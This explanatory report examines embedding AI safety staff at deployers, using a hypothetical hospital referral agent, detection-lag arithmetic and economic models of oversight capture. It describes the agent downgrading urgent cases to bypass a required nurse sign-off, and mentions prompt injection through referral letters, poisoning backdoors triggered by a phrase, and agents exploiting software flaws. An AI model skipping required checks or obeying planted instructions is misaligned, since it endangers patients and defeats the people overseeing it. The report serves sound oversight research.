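# Embedding technical safety staff inside organizations that deploy AI

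## What embedded safety staff do and who employs them

Embedded safety staff are people trained in how AI systems fail and how people abuse them, and they work day to day inside an organization that uses such systems. Most AI safety specialists instead work at the companies that build the models, where they test a model before release and then monitor its traffic across all customers. Other industries have long had on-site safety staff, such as the US nuclear regulator's resident inspectors at power plants and the safety officers on large building sites, but the practice is new in AI. Its supporters hope that someone who sees the system at work every day will shorten the detection lag, the time between the start of a problem and the moment someone able to act on it recognizes it. The main worry is capture, in which overseers drift toward serving the interests of the people they oversee.

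Suppose a hospital buys an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks and operates other software) to handle referrals. The agent reads letters from family doctors, picks a clinic, grades the urgency, books a slot and writes to the patient. The company that trained the underlying model and offers it to others is the developer. The hospital, which uses the system in its own work, is the deployer. Often a separate software firm has built the referral product on the developer's model, which makes it harder to decide who should be told about a fault.

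Misuse is a person using an AI system for a harmful or forbidden purpose, such as a clerk getting the agent to pull up a neighbor's psychiatric referral. Misbehavior is an AI system acting against what its operator intended or allowed, without a person directing it to. For example, the hospital might require a nurse's sign-off on every urgent case, and the agent might start grading urgent cases as routine because routine cases clear the queue faster. Misuse can look exactly like misbehavior in the logs. If an outsider hides an instruction in the text of a referral letter and the agent follows it, that is misuse, because a person is behind it. The difference matters because the hospital can discipline a clerk or block a sender, while a fault in the agent calls for a change to its settings or to the model.

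### A week at the hospital

Suppose also that one embedded safety specialist works at this hospital. The specialist's week is invented, but job advertisements for related roles list most of its tasks.

On Monday the developer releases a new version of the model. Before the hospital switches over, the specialist runs the new version on several hundred old referrals for which senior nurses have decided the right clinic and urgency, and compares the results with the old version's. A public benchmark is a poor substitute because it doesn't reflect this hospital's abbreviations, bad scans and patients. The specialist also scores groups of patients separately, because a good average can hide a bad result for one group, such as children.

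The specialist spends Tuesday on the logs, which record each letter the agent read, each change it made in the booking system and each message it sent. Nobody can read them all, so the specialist reads the entries that an automatic monitor has flagged. The specialist also reads a random sample, because the monitor catches only the kinds of trouble it was set up to catch.

On Wednesday the cardiology clinic complains that few cases are appearing on its urgent list. The cause could be fewer patients or a broken data feed, but the specialist traces twenty cases back and finds that the agent downgraded them whenever the nurses' sign-off queue was full. If the downgrading began on March 1 and the specialist recognizes it on March 18, the detection lag is 17 days. If the specialist has stop authority, the right to halt a system or a use without the operating manager's prior consent, they can restrict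 the agent to drafting that afternoon. Otherwise they have to write to the outpatient manager, who may be reluctant to restrict the agent because it has been improving waiting times.

On Thursday the specialist removes the agent's ability to lower an urgency grade and limits each clerk's account to patients of that clerk's own clinic, which also blocks access to the neighbor's psychiatric file. On Friday the specialist reports the fault to the developer. Some hospitals insist on zero data retention, a contract term under which the developer does not keep a customer's prompts and outputs. The developer's staff then cannot look up what happened, so the specialist has to build a test case with invented patients that reproduces the fault.

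### Four possible employers

The same person could do this work for any of four employers, but the reporting line would differ. The reporting line is the chain of people who receive a staff member's findings and decide that person's pay and career.

| Employer | Who pays | Who can dismiss | Who hears the findings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | The developer, from what customers pay it | The developer; the hospital can ask for a replacement or end the contract | The developer's managers, and the hospital's staff as the work or the contract requires |
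| Deployer | The hospital | The hospital | The hospital's managers; the developer only if the hospital passes them on |
| Third party | The client, usually the hospital or a vendor | The third party; the client can decline to renew | The client, and others only if the contract allows |
| Regulator | Taxpayers, or the industry through fees | The regulator | The regulator, then the hospital, sometimes the public |

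Real jobs fit this scheme only roughly. The closest match among staff employed by the developer is a role that OpenAI advertises for public-sector customers. According to OpenAI's *Forward Deployed Security Engineer*, the engineer works on site from design through daily operation, sets up access controls and authentication, and maintains monitoring through regular security assessments and threat monitoring. These are mostly computer security duties aimed at keeping adversaries out, and the posting doesn't mention agents that exceed their instructions. OpenAI's agreement to place its engineers at the Pentagon is another case in which the developer employs the embedded staff.

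A hospital that wants its own specialist has to compete on pay with employers such as OpenAI, which offers $266,000 to $445,000 plus equity for the security post.

Among third parties, Apollo Research comes closest to the imaginary week. It studies how models might deceive their overseers and sells Watcher, a product that monitors coding agents. The engineer in Apollo Research's *Forward Deployed Engineer (Product)* configures monitors, policies and permissions for each customer and checks that the monitoring still works on that customer's real traffic. About 40% of the job is deployment and integration, 30% is support, and 30% is pre-sales work, which includes running trials that "convert the pilot into a production contract". In one sample project, a customer's monitors raise too many alarms, its engineers are annoyed, and its security lead is questioning the renewal. The engineer is to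 retune the monitors and win the customer back. The same person is therefore deciding how sensitive the monitors should be and trying to keep the customer, although retuning may well be right, since people ignore a noisy monitor. The engineer has no sales quota, and the post does not require a formal AI safety background.

A third-party assessor is given access to examine a system but is employed by neither its developer nor its deployer. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies AI agents against its own security standard, hires for a similar role. AIUC's *Forward-Deployed Engineer* (2026) describes an engineer who connects the agent of a customer seeking certification to AIUC's test system, runs the evaluations, delivers the results and decides whether the customer meets the standard. AIUC pairs the engineer with a commercial colleague on each account. Many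 customers sell agents to other businesses, so the assessor may never see the organization that uses the agent, such as a hospital.

Assessors have also begun to work on site at a developer. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring, under protocols that cover conflicts of interest, cool-off periods and publication. What they learn there about a safeguard may not hold once a hospital connects the model to its booking system. There seems to be no public example yet of a regulator stationing an inspector with an AI system at a deployer.

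### The forward-deployed engineer

Forward-deployed engineers are the closest thing to embedded safety staff that exists in large numbers. They are employed by a vendor and work inside a customer's organization to make the vendor's product work there. The practice comes from Palantir, an American data-analysis company. *Forward Deployed Engineers and the Future of AI Engineering*, by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, dates the practice to about two decades ago, when Palantir sent engineers to government sites to work on networks with no outside connection. *Forward deployed engineers* (Nazarova, 2026) traces the job title to 2011, when Palantir renamed its solutions and integration engineers. *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?* (Orosz, 2025) reports that until 2016 Palantir had more forward-deployed engineers than ordinary software engineers. One of them told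 Orosz about working on the final assembly line at Airbus.

OpenAI set up its own team in 2025. Matthew Fitzpatrick, in *How to make AI work in your enterprise through integration, not silos*, reports that job postings for the role rose by more than 800% that year, and Nazarova counts over 7,300 postings in the United States in the first nine months of 2026. Both writers run companies that sell this kind of work. Fore (2026), in *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley*, puts the pay at more than $188,000.

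The large vendors then turned teams into business units, all within about two months of 2026:

- On May 4 Anthropic announced a services company with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs for mid-sized customers. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) gives neither a budget nor a headcount; Fortune (2026) reported about $1.5 billion in committed capital.
- On May 11 OpenAI (2026) launched the OpenAI Deployment Company, which it controls, with more than $4 billion of initial investment and about 150 engineers and deployment specialists to come from the purchase of a consulting firm, Tomoro. A second purchase in July raised the number of engineers to hundreds, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026).
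- On June 30 Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, followed with a $1 billion unit. Quartz (2026) reported a workforce in the thousands, in groups of five or six per client.
- On July 2 Microsoft announced Microsoft Frontier Company, with $2.5 billion and 6,000 industry and engineering experts placed with customers.

Some of this growth comes from relabeling existing staff, as it did at Palantir in 2011. Microsoft staffed its unit mostly with people it already employed (Tolomia, 2026), and AWS said it would fill some roles by moving its own staff.

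An engagement usually begins with a search for profitable uses. OpenAI describes diagnosing where AI can create the most value, choosing a few workflows with the customer's leaders, and then having engineers build inside the organization and connect the models to its data, tools and controls. Anthropic gives the example of a group of medical practices, where engineers work with clinicians and IT staff to build tools for documentation, medical coding and insurers' prior approvals. These engineers would be well placed to notice a referral agent going wrong, at least while they are there. AWS engagements run in cycles of roughly 45 days, and Amazon presents the customer's self-sufficiency at the end as a selling point. Its engineers leave behind documentation and trained staff, but the hospital must then find for itself any fault that appears in the third month, after a model update or a change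 in the mix of patients.

### Safety and revenue in the job descriptions

Fitzpatrick, whose company Invisible Technologies places embedded engineers, argues that closeness to the work improves governance because the engineer agrees with the customer's experts on how to judge the system before anyone builds it, and designs human checks into the workflow. Practices at two other companies give this some support. According to Nazarova, OpenAI's engineers agree on evaluations with the customer and release an agent when it passes them, and the customer-service company Sierra turns mistakes found in sampled conversations into tests that run before every release. Dynamo AI, which sells safety tools, goes further by having its engineers install guardrails, evaluation systems and monitoring for customers, many of them in regulated industries.

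Job descriptions at the big developers focus heavily on adoption. OpenAI's *Forward Deployed Engineer* defines success as "production adoption, measurable workflow impact, and eval-driven feedback". Evaluations can test safety, but they can just as easily measure whether a tool saves time. OpenAI also wants people in this role who "spot risks early and adjust without slowing down", which suggests that risk comes second to speed. The engineer in OpenAI's *Forward Deployed Software Engineer* works closely with the sales staff on the same account.

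Anthropic's postings, both now closed, are similar. *Forward Deployed Engineer* describes a role that involves driving adoption and looking for new uses of AI throughout the engagement, while "maintaining our high standards for safety and reliability". That clause is the closest the posting comes to a safety duty, and it sets no specific task. *Head of Forward Deployed Engineering*, the posting for the team's manager, lists pricing and measures of "adoption velocity" among the responsibilities, but no safety duty. The desired skills include balancing investment in customers with "revenue accountability".

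OpenAI and Anthropic have placed their safety specialists outside these engineering roles. At OpenAI, a central team investigates misuse of its products and builds systems to detect it. The team described in OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* works on misbehavior by agents, partly by turning real failures into training material. The forward-deployed engineer is supposed to pass on what they learn in the field. But even a careful engineer whose success depends on the referral agent going live has a reason to treat an odd result as a defect to fix later, and none of the jobs in these postings includes recommending that the hospital switch the agent off.

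Ng writes that clients find it hard to get vendor-neutral engineers, since the engineers are there to integrate one vendor's product deeply into the company. Ng's concern is clients' freedom to change suppliers, but the same job would also make it awkward for the engineer to tell the hospital that a competitor's model grades urgency more safely.

### Models from other fields

Very little has been published about embedded AI safety staff. The material is mostly job advertisements, launch announcements and commentary, much of it by firms that sell the service. Job advertisements show what employers hope someone will do, but little about the daily work. The four vendors' announcements don't include how many faults placed engineers caught, how long detection took, or which uses they stopped. Anyone designing such a post for AI therefore has to borrow from older embedded safety posts.

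Clinical informatics liaisons are nurses, doctors or pharmacists trained in information systems who split their time between the wards and the IT department. They take complaints about software to the people who can change it. At some hospitals, informatics staff already check clinical AI.

Military advisers, such as lawyers and specialists in civilian harm, sit on a commander's staff and point out risks in a plan before the operation. The commander can usually overrule them, so their influence depends on how early they see the plan and who else hears their advice.

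Field safety officers check work on building sites and drilling platforms against the rules and permits, and at many companies they can stop it immediately. Some work for the site's owner and others for a contractor or an outside firm, so the question of who employs safety staff came up in these industries long before it did in AI.

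## What can be detected at the deployer and what at the developer

The hospital's specialist traced the missing cardiology cases to the nurses' full sign-off queue. The developer's staff could not have done this, because they can't see the queue and don't know how many urgent cases the clinic normally gets. But a developer with thousands of customers can spot an attack that any one hospital might meet once in several years. The value of an embedded specialist therefore depends on how many problems require local knowledge to recognize.

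### What the deployer knows

The hospital knows what it wants the agent to do. Lowering an urgency grade without a nurse's sign-off is a fault only if the hospital requires that sign-off, and the agent's output may look the same either way. The hospital also knows its users' roles, so when a clerk opens a psychiatric referral, it can check the staff directory to see whether the clerk works for the patient's clinic. And the hospital eventually learns what happened to the patient. If a patient whom the agent graded as routine has a heart attack three weeks later, the admission record points to the mistake, although someone still has to connect that record to the agent's logs.

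The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies of faults that tests before release can miss. In a medical study, models with strong benchmark scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. In an experiment, models that researchers had fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models. Both studies show that standard tests miss faults, but they do not show that a specialist on site would catch them.

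### Is safety a property of the model?

*AI safety is not a model property* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, 2024) argues that most safety questions can't be answered without knowing where and how the model will be used. Its main example is phishing. A phishing email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click a link. The harm is in the linked web page, which the model has no access to. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails, including honest marketing. Similarly, a model can't determine whether an essay question is homework. Anyone who wants to misuse a model can leave out incriminating facts, so Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defenses against misuse must be outside the model.

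This supports embedded staff only in part. The outside defenses that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind are often at the target of the attack, such as the email filter of the company receiving a phishing message, and that company may be neither developer nor deployer. They also think that whoever hosts a model can detect misuse afterwards far more easily than the model can refuse it in advance. An analyst can look at hundreds of requests from one account and sometimes match them to a real attack. This favors monitoring by the developer, at least when the developer hosts the model.

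Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mainly about misuse and expected their argument to apply less strongly to accidents and other failures. It still applies well to the referral agent, whose downgrading was wrong because of a rule this hospital had set. But an agent that reads a hospital's letters and booking system has much more context than a chatbot answering a single request, so missing context is a smaller problem than it was in 2024. An outsider who writes to the hospital can still choose what the letter says.

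The main reply is that some dangers are the same in every setting. Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They had also listed sexual images made without consent, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model can't verify consent. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe answered that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the place of use, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) similarly distinguishes alignment, which often depends on context and preferences, from capability control, which sets hard limits that should hold even when someone is trying to get around them.

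Biological weapons are the hardest case for the context argument. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that a model's information would help much, because the difficult steps are in the laboratory and most of the questions along the way would be about ordinary biology. But Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. No hospital needs its referral agent to explain how to make a pathogen spread faster, so a developer can block such requests for all hospitals at once without knowing anything about them.

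### What the developer knows

A developer knows what data it trained the model on, what safety problems arose during development and how the model performed on internal tests. Developers keep much of this private, according to Bengio and colleagues, so the hospital may spend weeks discovering a weakness that the developer has already documented. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that users understand best how they will use a system but may not know the failure modes that others found further up the supply chain, so nobody has all the information. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) describes the same split in hiring, where a human resources department can see the software's outputs but depends on the model's provider and the software firm to learn how it works.

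The developer can also look inside the model. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists five things to monitor: hardware, inputs, the model's internal computations, the reasoning that some models write out before answering, and outputs. A hospital that buys access over the internet sees the inputs and outputs and perhaps some of the reasoning. Monitoring the internal computations for signs of deception requires access to the running model, and current methods are unreliable even with that access. It could still help with dormant faults. The update reports that as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data can make a model misbehave when it encounters a particular phrase. A specialist reading the agent's output would see nothing wrong until someone used that phrase.

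If a separate firm built the referral product, the information is split among three organizations. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) sorts the information available after release into data on how a model is integrated and used, data on how people use the applications built on it, and data on impacts and incidents. In the hospital example, the developer would hold most of the data on model integration and use, the product firm most of the data on application use, and the hospital most of the data on impacts and incidents.

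### A model of detection lag

A simple model shows how detection lag depends on where the reviewer sits:

catches per day = tasks reviewed per day × failure rate × chance of recognition

The "failure rate" here covers misuse as well as misbehavior. When the result is small, it nearly equals the chance of detecting the problem on a given day. The average wait for a detection, in days, is 1 divided by the result. All the numbers below are illustrative.

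| Problem | Reviewer | Tasks reviewed per day | Failure rate | Chance of recognition | Catches per day | Average wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: wrong urgency grade, visible only against local records | Hospital specialist | 50 | 1 in 500 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 17 days |
| A | Developer without those records | Any number | 1 in 500 | 0 | 0 | Never |
| B: rare misuse | Hospital specialist | 50 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.6 | 0.00003 | 91 years |
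| B | Developer | 10 million | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 2 days |

In Case A, the specialist has an even chance of catching the fault within 12 days, but about one time in twenty it takes more than seven weeks. If the hospital handles 500 referrals a day, the agent misgrades about one patient a day, or 17 over the average wait. Recognizing every bad grade on sight would shorten the average wait only to 10 days. Reading 100 letters a day instead of 50, with the original 0.6 chance of recognition, would shorten it to about 8. The model also assumes that the necessary records already exist. If the only evidence is a heart attack three weeks later, the wait is three weeks longer.

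Case A makes the extreme assumption that the developer never recognizes a bad grade. The agent might write in its reasoning that it is lowering a grade because the queue is full, and an automatic monitor could detect that. But if the developer screened all 500 of the hospital's referrals and recognized 1% of the bad grades, it would still take an average of 100 days to recognize one, about six times as long as the specialist.

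In Case B, detection depends on volume. At 500 referrals a day, the hospital would meet this misuse about once in five and a half years, so on most days the specialist has nothing to find. The developer processes ten cases of it a day across all its customers, and it needs to recognize only one in twenty to learn within two days that this kind of misuse is happening somewhere. But it would miss the other nineteen, probably including any case at the hospital.

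### False alarms

The two-day figure also leaves out false flags. If the developer's screen wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless tasks, then 10 million tasks a day produce about 10,000 false flags, against one real catch every two days. Checking each flag for five minutes would take more than 100 full-time staff. The detection lag ends only when someone reads the flag, so if the developer has enough people to check only 500 flags a day, picked at random, the average lag rises from 2 days to 40.

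Developers can get around much of this by looking at accounts instead of single tasks. If an account sends 100 tasks and all are misuse, a screen with 5% recognition flags about five of them, while 100 harmless tasks produce a false flag about one time in ten. If the developer alerts its staff only when an account gets three or more flags in 100 tasks, it catches about 88% of these misusers, and false alarms fall from 10,000 a day to about 15. The real improvement would be smaller because errors cluster within accounts. A security researcher's legitimate work may set off the screen every day, and an attacker who has found wording that gets past it will use that wording again.

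### How zero data retention limits the developer

A developer could count flags without keeping any text, but the count is of little use when each step of an attack looks ordinary by itself. Zero data retention causes the most trouble in these cases. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the existing safety systems for zero-retention customers still evaluate each interaction, but only individually. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will work. Espionage and extortion campaigns may also show up only across many requests. Once the text is gone, the developer also can't search last month's traffic for a trick it learned about today.

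Developers may see even less of how customers use a model when those customers buy through a cloud company. In its strictest retention mode, AWS writes no requests or responses to durable storage and shares none with the model's developer.

In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring organizations that use its most capable models to let it keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days. Its staff could read them only in restricted circumstances, such as after an automatic flag. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found retention hard to accept, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Similarly, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, a program that gives defenders wider access to its models' hacking-related abilities, doesn't include zero data retention by default.

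Both companies have since designed software that looks for patterns across interactions without letting their own staff read the text. OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing in August 2026. When it flags something, OpenAI learns only the category and severity, and the customer investigates with its own records. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in September. The customer can store the logs in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys, Anthropic's software analyzes a rolling window of traffic, and the flags go to the customer's staff. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported the start of a public beta in November. Each flag arrives as a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or responses. The system looks for misuse and for agents that go beyond what their users intended, for instance by exploiting a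 software flaw to get into a database. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is fully available, some eligible customers can use Anthropic's Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal work.

These designs move the investigation to the deployer. Suppose the hospital receives a flag for possible stolen credentials. Someone there has to open the stored logs, find the account, ask the nurse who owns it whether the work was theirs, and lock it if not. If nobody at the hospital is trained to do this, the flag goes uninvestigated. The need for someone with this training may be the strongest practical argument for embedded staff, because it applies even to problems that the developer's software is better at finding.

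It's too early to say how well the new systems work. Neither company's announcement gives a detection rate or a false alarm rate. Both describe comparing activity across sessions and accounts, but neither describes comparing traffic across customers, which is what gives the developer its advantage in Case B.

### Automated screening at the deployer

The hospital could also automate its checks, with a program that compares each day's 500 referrals with the nurses' past decisions and the state of the sign-off queue. If the program recognized 30% of bad grades, half the specialist's rate, the average wait in Case A would fall from 17 days to a little over 3. A false alarm rate of 1%, ten times the developer's, would produce only five false flags a day, which one person could check in a morning. A deployer can use a much more sensitive monitor than a developer can because it has fewer tasks to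 check.

The same program would still take about 18 years to catch the misuse in Case B, and it doesn't replace the specialist's random sample.

Few deployers seem close to this. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites a 2025 Gradient Flow finding that fewer than half of organizations actively monitor the AI systems they use, and only 9% of small firms do. For most organizations, then, the realistic alternative to an embedded specialist may be no monitoring.

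### What each should catch first

The deployer should take the lead on problems that take local knowledge to recognize, which include wrong results in its own work, staff who use the system outside their role, and agents that break the organization's own rules. These failures also tend to be frequent enough for one person with a decent monitor to find. The developer should take the lead on misuse that is rare, severe and much the same everywhere, on attacks spread over many customers, and on faults in the model itself. If an outsider hides an instruction in a referral letter to a hospital, the developer may have seen the same text at other customers, and the hospital can check whether the letter came from a family doctor.

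Deployers and developers need to share findings with each other, and the model can be used to estimate how much time this could save. Suppose 20 hospitals use the same agent with the same fault, and each has a specialist like the one in Case A. Working alone, each hospital takes 17 days on average to find the fault. Together they average 1.2 catches a day, so the first catch comes in under a day on average. If that hospital tells the developer and the developer warns the rest, the other 19 save more than two weeks on average, as does any hospital without a specialist. This assumes that the hospitals share the fault. The downgrading might come from one hospital's settings, but the developer can only check that after somebody reports it.

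A developer that has caught a new kind of misuse can describe it to its customers, who can then search their own logs for it. Under zero data retention, those may be the only logs available to search.

Bengio and colleagues describe information sharing between developers, deployers and infrastructure providers as fragmented. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reports that software providers have in some settings shifted responsibility for risks onto users who lack the practical control to manage them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that companies monitor failures using only the operational data they can access, and recommends adding outside sources such as users, auditors and public incident databases. A hospital may also prefer not to disclose an embarrassing fault, and a specialist whose pay depends on the hospital may go along with that.

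## How pay and dependence can distort safety work

The detection lag calculations assume that reviewers look as hard as they can and report whatever they find. People may do neither if their bonus depends on something else, or if they depend on someone who would rather not hear about a fault. Three economic models explain how this happens. They are theoretical and were not written with AI in mind, but the hospital's staff fit the roles well. Economists call anyone hired to act for someone else an "agent", but this section uses "worker" because the hospital already has an AI agent.

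### Rewarding what can be measured

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) argue in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that many jobs pay a fixed wage, even when the employer has a good measure of output, because most jobs contain several tasks. A bonus for one task draws attention away from the others. For example, a teacher paid by test scores may neglect students' curiosity and writing, which the tests don't measure.

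In their model, the worker divides attention among tasks, and how burdensome the work is depends only on the total attention given. Up to some point the worker doesn't mind working, and will do that much for a fixed wage and split the time as the employer asks. The employer has imperfect measures of some tasks and none of others, and pays a fixed sum plus a commission on whatever it can measure. The worker dislikes risk, while the employer is indifferent to it.

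Suppose a vendor's forward-deployed engineer will willingly work 40 hours a week on a fixed wage and divide the time as the vendor asks. Hours spent on adoption raise the usage figures, but hours spent looking for faults aren't measured. A week's work is worth $10 × adoption hours × fault-finding hours, so the vendor asks for a 20–20 split, which produces $4,000. Now the vendor adds a commission on usage, and the engineer works 50 hours. Every hour spent on faults would reduce the commission, so the engineer spends all 50 on adoption and the value of the work falls to zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when work is worth nothing without the unmeasured task, the best commission is zero, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk.

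Real engineers would probably keep looking for some faults out of conscience or curiosity. The model has a milder version for this, in which the tasks compete only partly. If the usage figures are accurate, then:

best commission per adoption hour = value of an adoption hour − (value of a fault-finding hour × fault-finding hours lost per extra adoption hour)

If an adoption hour is worth $100, a fault-finding hour is worth $150, and each extra hour of adoption work displaces 0.6 hours of fault-finding, the best commission is $10. If a fault-finding hour is worth $200 instead, the best commission is minus $20, and the vendor should discourage adoption work. Noise in the usage figures moves the best commission closer to zero, because the vendor has to compensate a risk-averse worker for unpredictable pay.

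Some evidence fits the model, though it comes from selling electronic components, which is very different from looking for faults in a hospital's software. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics firms which found that difficulty in measuring each salesperson's sales was the best predictor that a firm would employ its own sales force instead of using independent representatives.

Besides a fixed wage, another option in the model is to split the job, so that one worker does the tasks that are hard to measure, with weak incentives, and another does the easy ones, with strong incentives. Apollo Research instead has one engineer do both kinds of work, tuning a customer's monitors and doing pre-sales work. AIUC comes closer to a split by pairing its engineer with a commercial colleague. Splitting has limits, because whoever builds the referral tool can always work faster by taking less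 care.

The model also implies that employers should tightly limit side work when the main task is hard to measure, because they can't use a commission to draw attention back to that task. A hospital might therefore bar its specialist from consulting for AI vendors, even those it doesn't buy from.

### Paying for silence

In Jean Tirole's 1986 model of a hierarchy, a principal hires a supervisor to watch a worker, but the supervisor and the worker can make a secret deal. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of something the principal wants to know, and can hide proof but can't forge it. The principal knows this and sets the supervisor's pay so that a deal isn't worth making.

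In the original, the hidden fact is the worker's productivity. In the hospital version, the principal is the hospital's board, the supervisor is the embedded specialist, and the watched party is the vendor of the referral agent. The specialist has found a fault that would cost the vendor its contract. Reporting it earns the specialist a reward. Silence earns at most the favors that the vendor can pass on, less the expected penalty if the silence comes to light. The specialist therefore reports when:

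reward + (chance of discovery × penalty) ≥ value of concealment to the vendor × share that can reach the specialist

If concealment is worth $2 million to the vendor and a tenth of that can reach the specialist, the reward for reporting plus the expected penalty for concealment must total at least $200,000. A 10% chance of discovery and a penalty of $500,000 in lost earnings would contribute $50,000, leaving $150,000 for the reward. The hospital pays the reward only when there is something to report, so if that happens one year in twenty, the average cost is $7,500 a year. The hospital may also have to raise the specialist's overall pay, because a rare, large reward makes income uncertain and a risk-averse specialist will want compensation for that. A bigger problem is forgery. Someone who stands to earn $150,000 for a finding could try thousands of odd referral letters until the agent mishandles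 one, then present the result as a serious fault.

The share that reaches the specialist comes from a later version of the theory. Tirole (1992), in *Collusion and the Theory of Organizations*, took the cost of passing favors as given. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) derives it from the supervisor's dislike of risk and finds that it varies with the stakes. The one-tenth in the example may therefore not hold for a fault worth $20 million.

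The vendor could also pay the specialist not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this kind of deal to Tirole's model and finds that the principal can ignore it if supervision is likely to turn up information and takes little effort. In the hospital example, suppose the specialist has a 5% chance of finding the $2 million fault, and looking takes effort that the specialist values at $5,000. The reward must then cover the $200,000 in favors plus $5,000 ÷ 0.05, or $300,000 in total, to make looking worthwhile. If the same effort had a 50% chance of success, $210,000 would be enough. Good logs and monitoring software make faults easier to find, which also reduces the reward needed to keep a specialist honest.

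### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. When a subordinate knows more than the boss, the boss can hold formal authority while the subordinate holds real authority.

In this model, a boss and a subordinate have to choose among several projects that look alike at first, some of them bad enough that nobody would pick blindly. Each can spend effort on learning what the projects would yield, and each succeeds with some probability. Neither pay nor bonuses affect the subordinate's choices. A boss who has learned the facts picks the project that is best for the boss. A boss who hasn't will approve the subordinate's recommendation, because it is usually better than doing nothing. Before subtracting the cost of the boss's own investigation:

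value to the boss = E × B + (1 − E) × e × a × B

B is the value of the boss's favorite project, E is the chance that the boss is informed, and e is the chance that the subordinate is. The last term, a, is the fraction of B that the boss gets on average from the subordinate's favorite project.

Suppose the outpatient manager has to approve each change to the referral agent's settings, on the advice of the vendor's engineer. The best change is worth $100,000 to the manager, and the engineer's preferred change is worth $60,000. The manager knows enough to choose 20% of the time, and the engineer 90%. Although the engineer has no right to decide, the manager follows the engineer's advice in 72% of cases. The manager chooses independently in 20% and changes nothing in the remaining 8%, when neither knows enough. The expected value to the manager is $63,200.

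Now the hospital hires a specialist who shares the manager's aims and raises the manager's chance of being informed to 60%. The expected value rises to $81,600. But the engineer may investigate less after being overruled more often. If the engineer's chance of being informed falls to 70%, the expected value is $76,800. The specialist is still worth up to $13,600 per decision.

Overload and urgency have the opposite effect. A manager who runs ten clinics, or who has until Friday to approve a model update, will learn less and approve more.

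Subordinates may also withhold what they know. Suppose the engineer benefits half as much from the manager's favorite change as from their own. The engineer gets their own favorite 90% of the time if the manager is uninformed, but always gets the manager's favorite if the manager is informed. The engineer therefore loses by helping the manager understand the system. Aghion and Tirole find that subordinates share more when their aims are closer to the boss's. A boss can also build a reputation for overruling people only on important matters, which gives subordinates more reason to investigate.

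Stop authority gives the specialist some formal authority. Under the model, this should make the specialist investigate harder, because the manager can't overrule the result. However, the manager will have to accept some unwanted halts. Aghion and Tirole also describe an intermediate arrangement they call contingent delegation, in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the boss can reverse the decision later at a cost. For example, the specialist could halt the referral agent at once, and a senior committee could restart it after a review.

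### How the pressures differ by employer

The vendor's engineer has the hardest position in Tirole's model, because the party with something to hide is also the engineer's employer. The vendor can reward silence with ordinary bonuses and promotions, which are legal and easy to give. If a quarter of the $2 million could reach the engineer over a career, a reward for reporting would have to be at least $500,000 to match it, and the hospital can't easily reward another company's employee. The engineer also has to keep the hospital as a customer, and telling the vendor that the hospital's clerks are reading their neighbors' files could damage that relationship. Removing sales quotas, as Apollo Research has done, helps with the first economic model more than with the second, since the engineer's managers will still notice which customers renew.

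The hospital's own specialist depends on it for pay, which can be a reason to stay silent even if nobody offers a bribe. Suppose the specialist earns $200,000 a year and would lose half a year's pay if dismissed. If reporting the downgraded cardiology cases raises the chance of dismissal by 20 percentage points, the expected loss from reporting is $20,000. With no reward for reporting and a 10% chance that silence is discovered, the penalty for silence would have to be at least $200,000, a full year's pay, to offset that loss.

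Having the specialist report to someone other than the outpatient manager could remove much of this pressure, because a manager who has no say in the specialist's pay or career has little to offer or threaten. But the specialist would still work for the board, which may also want to hide the fault from the developer, the regulator or patients. Boeing employees who check aircraft for the US aviation regulator face a similar conflict.

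A third-party assessor depends less on the outpatient manager than embedded staff do, but usually needs the client to renew the contract. A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat tried to reduce this dependence by paying auditors from a common pool. An inspector paid by a regulator doesn't need the client to renew a contract.

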